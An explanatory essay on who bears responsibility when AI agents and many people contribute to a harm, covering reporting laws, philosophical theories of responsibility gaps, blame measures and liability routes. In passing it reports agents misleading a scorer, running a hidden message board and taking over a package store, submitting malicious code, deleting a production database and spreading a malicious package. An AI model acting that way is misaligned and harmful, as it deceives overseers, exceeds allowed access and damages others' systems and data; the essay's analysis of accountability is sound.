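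Neither law generally requires anyone to have broken a rule. Under the EU Act, an incident counts if a system directly or indirectly leads to death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Harm to fundamental rights, however, counts only if it breaches EU law. Serious harm can therefore qualify even when it results from several reasonable approvals.

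Neither law covers most near misses. The EU code calls for data on near misses only where they appear connected to a serious incident. California's deception category is the main exception because it requires no injury, but it excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents tried to mislead a scorer during a hacking test, and lawyers could argue about whether the category covers that. During AISI's tests, an agent submitted malicious code that a volunteer maintainer refused. The attempt probably fell outside both laws because it had caused no serious harm.

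Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others about unsafe situations in aviation, including those that ended harmlessly. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the person reports them within ten days. Neither the EU nor the California law creates a similar system for people who run AI agents.

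## Who is responsible when many people each did a small part

A review can explain how a loss happened without settling who should pay for it or whose fault it was. Arguments about this often go wrong because "responsible" has at least four meanings:

- Causal responsibility means that a person's decision helped to produce the outcome.
- Blame means that the person should have decided differently, given what they knew or ought to have known.
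- Answerability is a duty to explain the outcome and say what will change.
- A duty to repair is an obligation to put the harm right, usually by paying.

Different people can cause a failure, deserve blame for it, have to explain it, and have to put it right. In the invoice case, three department heads helped cause the overpayment, and it is arguable whether any of them deserves blame. Their directors have to explain it, and the supplier probably has to return the money.

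### Many hands

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed a little. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, gave it that name. The argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they helped to cause it, and did so neither under compulsion nor in ignorance.
2. In a large organisation, many people contribute to each outcome in many different ways.
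3. Most of them can therefore say that their part was small, that they had no real choice or that they didn't know what the others were doing.
4. So it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them.

Thompson argued for examining each person's excuse to see whether it holds. He rejected two popular solutions, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone together, but he did not conclude that nobody is responsible.

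The main objection is that the difficulty is often exaggerated. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, argue that people move too quickly from "many contributed" to "we can't say who is responsible", mainly because of the method they use. The invoice case supports their argument, since anyone with the records can name all three approvers.

Describing the outcome narrowly also helps. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, points out that it may be impossible to name the person who caused the environmental damage from an oil spill, but easier to find who skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, "Who lost £53,900?" has no good answer, but "Who stopped rejecting re-issued invoices without telling finance?" does.

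Even after everyone has received their fair share of blame, the shares together may still seem too small for the harm. Da Silva's *Responsibility Gaps* (2024) mentions the Exxon Valdez oil spill as a possible example. Some individuals were responsible for the crash and its effects, but on leading theories their combined responsibility doesn't cover all the harm.

### Responsibility gaps

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, reached a stronger conclusion about machines that learn:

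1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules of behaviour while it operates.
3. Neither its manufacturer nor its operator can then predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. So in some cases nobody can justly be held responsible for what it does.

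In one of his examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and she misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and the building's owner only switched the lift on.

Most AI agents don't rewrite their own rules in quite this way, because the underlying model stays fixed between updates. But people can't predict an agent's individual actions either, so the argument still applies.

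Its weak point is the third step. People can control a risk without being able to predict the event. Nobody at PocketOS could have known that the coding agent would delete a volume that Friday, but keeping a powerful token out of its reach didn't require knowing that. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. The gap is therefore widest when nobody had a reason to expect even the general kind of harm. By December 2026, that is hard to say about an agent deleting data.

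### Responsibility voids

Braham and van Hees introduced the term "responsibility void" in 2011 for an outcome that several people produce together but for which none of them is responsible. Their argument doesn't depend on machines. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, set it out roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they can act as a moral agent, contributed causally and had a reasonable way to avoid contributing.
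2. When an outcome depends on several people's choices, each of them may fail at least one of these conditions.
3. Such an outcome has no responsible individual.

For example, suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say whether they will meet at a railway station or a café. One goes to the station and the other goes to the café. Neither is responsible for the missed meeting, because neither had an option that made it less likely.

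The objection is that people usually do have a better option. Braham and van Hees themselves found that voids can occur in committees, but only under conditions so restrictive that the voids may not matter much in practice. Each manager in the invoice case could have avoided any chance of contributing to the loss by leaving the old rule in place. If the managers understood the situation, as the model assumes, there is no void. If they did not, their best defence is ignorance, and whether it excuses them depends on whether they should have asked.

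Braham and van Hees also prove that if no single person can dictate the outcome, a procedure can rule out voids only by allowing different people to be responsible for different features of the outcome. A company that wants somebody to be responsible for every feature therefore has to accept divided responsibility or give one person control over the whole decision.

### The power to stop a harm alone

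Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, use a stricter definition, which counts people as responsible only if they could have prevented the outcome whatever anyone else did. Under this definition, if a company shares authority so that no one person could have prevented a failure in this way, no one is responsible for it.

In one of Jiang and Naumov's examples, the fish in a river die only if two factories both pollute it. Either factory could have saved the fish, so both are responsible, and each can blame the other. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion. The same is true of the three departments in the invoice case.

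One example of a responsibility gap is a prisoner who will be executed unless a clemency board and a governor both support mercy. If both refuse and the prisoner is innocent, neither is responsible under this definition, because neither could have prevented the execution alone. Making the decisions in sequence doesn't close this gap, though it can close others.

Suppose a company will halt a dangerous test only if its head of security and its head of research agree. If both let the test run, the company has created the same gap in responsibility. If either can halt it alone, both are responsible when neither does. Each might leave the decision to the other, but this arrangement still seems clearly better because one careful person is enough to stop the harm.

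### Putting numbers on responsibility and blame

These definitions treat responsibility as all or nothing. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern proposed measuring it by degree. A person's degree of responsibility is 1 ÷ (*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before that person's decision alone determined the outcome.

If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other voters have to switch before any one vote matters, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each winning vote already matters, so each of those voters has a degree of 1. In the invoice case, no other decision has to change first (*k* is 0), so each department and the supplier has a degree of 1, as in Audita's similar calculation. Each degree is calculated separately, so the degrees don't have to add up to 1.

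Blame also depends on what the person believed beforehand. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the person's average degree of responsibility across the situations they thought possible, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. If ten marksmen shoot a prisoner and only one rifle holds live bullets, the marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But if each marksman thought they had a one in ten chance of having the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 0.1.

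Suppose an approver at the manufacturer thought there was a 2% chance that the other two conditions held. The approver's degree of blame would then be (0.02 × 1) + (0.98 × 0) = 0.02.

A low degree of blame doesn't show that a decision was careful, because even 2% of £53,900 is £1,078. If a ten-minute call to the other departments would have revealed the problem, skipping it was probably unreasonable under the negligence formula. Even finance, which expected a mistake to cost at most £5,000, would have been accepting an expected loss of up to £100 to save ten minutes.

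The degree of blame also depends on which beliefs are used to judge it. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 if judged by what they actually believed, but high if judged by what they should have learned from reading the literature and checking the patient. Legal theories have used both standards, as well as a third, what the person believed after the harm, which is prone to hindsight bias.

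In the invoice case, this distinction separates departments that otherwise look identical. If finance made its change first, it would have found nothing alarming in a check of the current rules. Treasury made its change last, so it would have found in the same check that both other safeguards were gone. Judged by what each department should have known, treasury's blame is close to 1 and finance's remains low, unless finance also had a duty to follow later changes.

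A company can also use Chockler and Halpern's measure to identify risk before any loss. With all three safeguards in place, each has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 for keeping the money safe, because the other two would have to be removed before the money's safety depended on it alone. When finance removes its review, the scores of the remaining two rise to 1/2. When procurement then removes its check, the score for hourly settlement rises to 1. The company could require a senior person's approval before anyone removes a safeguard with a score of 1.

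### Dividing the loss

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, provides a way to split a bill, which neither measure does. Each party's share is the average amount it adds on joining, taken across every possible order in which the parties could join one at a time.

The three departments can join in six orders. The loss appears only when the last one joins, and each is last in two of the six. Each department's share is therefore a third of the £53,900, or about £17,967. If the supplier counts as a fourth party, each share falls to £13,475.

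Responsibility doesn't have to be divided equally. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) consider two self-driving cars that approach a snowy junction, fail to brake and crash. Braking would have given the first car an 80% chance of stopping and the second a 40% chance. Their method assigns the first car a responsibility of 0.64 and the second 0.24, because braking would have been more likely to stop the first. The remaining 0.12 belongs to neither car, because it is the chance that they would have crashed even if both had braked.

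If finance's reviewers would have caught the repeated invoices only half the time, finance's share falls to a sixth (£8,983) by the same reasoning. Procurement and treasury each owe five-twelfths (£22,458), because they removed safeguards that would certainly have worked.

| Measure | Each department's result | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | What people knew, and how to divide the cost |
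| Degree of blame | 0.02 | Whether they should have known more |
| Equal Shapley division | £17,967 | What people knew, what their duties were, and who acted last |

The Shapley division also depends on how one counts the parties. If finance's change had needed two signatures and each signer counted separately, the loss would be split into four equal shares, and finance would owe half of it instead of a third, even though the incident would be the same.

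These calculations leave out intentions and what else each person could have done, both of which Chockler and Halpern consider necessary for a moral judgement. Building the model behind the calculations also requires choices. Halpern notes in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that people's judgements about causes depend on what they regard as normal. The manufacturer may treat the supplier's re-issuing rule as part of the background because it was there first, and the supplier may treat hourly payment the same way.

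### Whether complete accountability is impossible

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, go further and present a theorem under which no division of responsibility can be satisfactory in some groups of people and AI agents. They set four requirements:

- Only those who causally affected an outcome can bear responsibility for it.
- Nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
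- At least one party must bear more than a trivial share.
- The shares must add up to 100%.

The theorem applies when people and agents influence one another in a loop. Each agent's autonomy is the product of two fractions: how far it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. *A* is the lowest autonomy in the loop. According to the theorem, nobody in the loop can foresee some outcomes with a probability above 1 − *A*. If the smallest loop has *n* members, their shares of responsibility can't total more than *n*(1 − *A*). This total is below 100% whenever *A* exceeds 1 − 1/*n*, a threshold called the "accountability horizon".

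With three members, the horizon is about 0.67. If *A* is 0.7, each member can bear at most 30% of the responsibility, so 10% belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that audits and oversight boards can't close this gap unless they also make the agents less autonomous.

The theorem also rests on three assumptions that real deployments often break. The first is that an agent's behaviour is a mixture of what a human would want and what the agent does on its own, which may be a tolerable simplification. The second is that people can foresee an outcome if and only if they can influence it, but an outside security researcher may predict an attack without being able to influence it. The third is that the loop settles into a stable state, which did not happen with the two agents that relayed messages to each other for nine days in *Agents of Chaos*.

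Most of the incidents in 2025 and 2026 had no suitable loop. The PocketOS agent deleted the database in nine seconds without anyone responding to it, and the agents in AISI's and Irregular's tests worked without help. Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that full accountability is always possible without such a loop, however autonomous the agents are. This result is odd because people had the least control in these cases.

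An approval prompt creates a loop between one user and one agent, with a horizon of 0.5. But users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93% of its requests. By that rough measure, the agent acts outside its supervisor's wishes 7% of the time, so *A* can't exceed 0.07. Nobody has measured *A* properly in a working deployment. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups. The test shows that the arithmetic is consistent, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show that the model fits real systems.

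The requirement about foresight is the biggest problem. Under it, someone who drops a brick from a roof, knowing there is a 5% chance of hitting a pedestrian, could bear at most 5% of the responsibility for the injury. Since nobody else caused it, the other 95% would belong to no one. The "impossibility" therefore arises even with one person and no AI or loop. It comes from treating a probability as a limit on someone's share of responsibility, which neither law nor ordinary morality does.

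The claim that full accountability is always possible below the horizon is doubtful because its proof assumes that the parties' foresight adds up to at least 100%. If three managers each foresaw a 2% chance of a loss, their foresight adds up to only 6%. The theorem shows that people can't limit everyone's responsibility to what they foresaw and also insist on allocating all the responsibility, but it doesn't show that AI agents have made accountability impossible.

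### Holding the organisation responsible

Another reply to the problem of many hands is that the organisation can be responsible even if no member is. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019), which builds on joint work with the philosopher Philip Pettit, sets three conditions for this. The group must be able to make judgements about right and wrong and act on them, have reasonable access to the information it needs, and control its own choices. A well-organised company can meet all three conditions, unlike a crowd.

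Pettit's main example is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing almost 200 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the operating company, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the harm. List and Pettit think the company itself bore the remaining responsibility.

List accepts that sometimes no one may be responsible, and does not infer that a group is responsible just because no individual is. A freak stampede in which pedestrians, police and council all behave properly may be such a case. A company differs from the crowd because it can change its own procedures.

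This fits OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face incident fairly well. The leaders who restarted the tests in July didn't know about the agents' message board, but other employees did, so the company had reasonable access to the information. It fits less well when two organisations are involved. The manufacturer and its supplier have no common goals or procedures, and neither do Anthropic and Irregular. Each company can answer for its own conduct, but no larger group exists to answer for their combined conduct.

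Thompson accepts that organisations can be liable, but objects to holding only the organisation responsible. Punishing an organisation hurts its members, including those who did nothing wrong. It also treats them all as equally guilty or equally innocent, and someone still has to make the repairs.

### Giving someone the duty in advance

Thompson proposes making particular people responsible for the organisation's design. After a failure, investigators separate individual mistakes from structural defects. The organisation then appoints overseers to watch for such defects and correct them or recommend corrections. If the overseers neglect this duty and another failure follows, they can be blamed for it, even if many people contributed to the harm.

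Thompson uses the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 as an example of how not to assign responsibility. In its 567-page report, the commission blamed a "failure of imagination" and stated that "information was not shared", without saying who should have shared it. Thompson thinks this made the report a poor guide to reform, because nobody can redesign a job without knowing what the person in it did and what else they could have done.

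The overseer of an agent deployment would be responsible for examining combinations of permissions, as would the named approver that the CAST review recommended for the manufacturer. Treasury's manager could then fairly say, "I asked, and the overseer approved it." When more than one company is involved, a contract could name who confirms that a test environment is offline.

The overseer may become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system that nobody could have checked. Thompson's proposal partly addresses this risk by requiring a separate office with the independence and information to do the job, rather than adding oversight to someone's existing duties. To avoid being a scapegoat, an agent's overseer would need at least a current list of the agent's permissions, enough time to review it and the authority to refuse a change.

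### Legal routes to compensation

Courts have long dealt with harms that have several causes, and many legal claims don't require an individual culprit. The details differ between countries, but English and American law offer several routes:

| Route | Does an individual have to be at fault? |
|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone has to be careless, but it can be the company itself |
| Vicarious liability | Yes, usually an employee |
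| Strict liability | No |
| Contract | Usually not, because breaking the promise is enough |
| Return of a mistaken payment | No |
| Pooled knowledge | No one person has to know everything, but other elements of the offence may need proof |

Negligence requires a failure to take reasonable care, and a company can be negligent by running an unsafe system of work even if every employee followed it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger after its chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it didn't need to find that any employee had been careless. But negligence law often doesn't cover purely financial losses, which are common when AI agents fail.

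Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. It helps an injured person when the employee who was careless can't afford the damages. It doesn't help if no employee was at fault, because the employer then has no wrong to answer for. The AI agent's own actions don't make the employer vicariously liable either, since an agent isn't a legal person and can't commit a wrong in law.

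Under strict liability, the injured person has to prove harm and its cause, but not carelessness. It traditionally covers defective products and unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. Courts have mostly applied the rule for dangerous activities to physical harm, so it may not cover a hacking agent with access to the live internet, even if running one seems unusually dangerous.

Companies can agree in advance, by contract, who is responsible. If Irregular had promised Anthropic a sealed test environment, an open connection would break that promise even if no one was careless. But suppliers often cap their liability, and a contract offers little help to people outside it, such as the owners of the 15 systems that ran Mythos 5's malicious package.

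In the invoice case, the manufacturer may be able to recover its loss without proving that anyone did wrong or deciding which department was to blame. English law generally lets people recover money they paid by mistake, even if they were careless. The supplier received £53,900 that nobody owed it, so it would normally have to give the money back. It might keep some if it had spent the money in good faith, and the manufacturer might recover little if the supplier went bankrupt.

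### Pooling what employees know

The American doctrine of collective knowledge addresses cases where information is scattered among employees. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, and the bank failed to file the legally required reports. The bank argued that no single employee had known enough to commit the offence. The appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew.

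Applying this to OpenAI would combine what one team saw in May, what the on-call staff found in June and what the leaders knew in July. The company would then count as having known about the internet access, the message board and the takeover of its package store before it restarted the tests.

Later American courts have been reluctant to use the doctrine to infer an intention to deceive from several employees' innocent states of mind. Knowing several facts is also not the same as understanding what they mean together. English criminal law has traditionally rejected combining employees' states of mind in this way. The manslaughter case against the Herald's operator collapsed in 1990 because prosecutors couldn't prove the offence against anyone senior enough to represent the company. Since 2008, British courts have been able to convict a company of manslaughter without first convicting any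 individual, if there was a gross failure in how the company organised its activities and senior management played a substantial part in it.

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) imagines an agent that hires people online to carry out separate parts of a crime. The workers may not know what they are part of, the user may have asked for something lawful, and the agent has no guilty mind in law. Krook proposes strict liability for users and workers who take commonly known risks, and for developers in cases of public harm or systemic risk. Strict criminal liability is harder to defend than strict liability for damages, because a conviction also condemns the person.

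### The new European directive and an American draft

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault.

Several provisions suit harms with many causes. Courts must consider how a product could foreseeably interact with other products when deciding whether it is defective, so an agent could be defective because of how it predictably interacts with another product. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, courts can presume it when the claimant shows that it is likely. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them, and a company can't reduce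 what it owes by showing that a third party also contributed.

This resembles Chockler and Halpern's measure, in which each of several causes can have a responsibility of 1. The companies can then divide the bill among themselves, which is closer to a Shapley division.

However, the directive would do little for the victims of most incidents described so far. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or loss of data. The directive excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. PocketOS, Hugging Face and the manufacturer would get nothing under it. Manufacturers sued under the directive can also defend themselves by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence would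 fit some of what Downer calls epistemic accidents. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

In the United States, the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). If the final wording required no proof of carelessness, a company in Hugging Face's position could claim damages without having to establish who at OpenAI knew what. An outsider whose system an agent attacks is clearly a third party, but a customer whose own agent deletes its database may not be. A rule aimed only at developers would also not cover a deploying company that gave a well-behaved agent reckless permissions.

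### For and against liability without fault

The best argument for strict liability is that it gives the company a reason to look for dangerous combinations. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing £1 million of harm to outsiders, and a £3,000 review of its permissions would halve that chance. The review prevents £5,000 of expected harm, so it is worth doing. If outsiders can never prove that anyone was careless, the company saves £3,000 by skipping the review, but if it has to pay for the harm regardless, it saves an expected £2,000 by doing the review.

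Negligence could give the same incentive if courts knew about the review and its cost. But victims would have to find out from records the company controls how it divided its approvals. Strict liability spares them that work. It also encourages companies to consider whether to run a risky agent at all, while negligence mainly encourages them to run it carefully.

Making the company pay doesn't require punishing its employees, so it is compatible with a just culture. In a case like the invoice loss, the victims could receive compensation even if all three managers had acted reasonably.

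Opponents reply that strict liability could discourage useful deployments, especially by small companies. This objection is stronger when an agent's benefits go mostly to the public but the company would pay for all the harm. A company may also hide incidents if admitting them costs it money, which makes reporting duties more important. And victims may take fewer precautions if someone else always pays. The usual answer is to reduce compensation for people who were careless themselves. For example, a court might award less to a business that had kept no separate backup.

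Strict liability also does little to deter a company that can't pay. A start-up with £2 million in assets has little financial reason to care whether an accident causes £2 million in damage or £50 million. Compulsory insurance would help victims, and insurers might demand evidence that somebody had examined the agent's permissions. But insurers have little claims history on which to base prices, and the risk may change each time a company replaces the model.

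Lawmakers also have to choose who compensates outsiders first. The developer understands the model best, but the deploying company grants the permissions and can most easily examine them together. When harm comes from combined permissions, it therefore seems sensible to make the deploying company pay first and let it recover money from developers and suppliers. This arrangement is less suitable when the model itself behaves unusually badly, as Mythos 5 did.

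International nuclear law, which offers a precedent, makes a plant's operator liable without fault, even if a supplier's mistake contributed, and requires the operator to have insurance or other financial security. In return, countries may cap the operator's liability, which leaves the public or the victims to bear any loss above the cap. Matthias points out that societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. With a cap, they may also share the cost of accidents that a company could have prevented.
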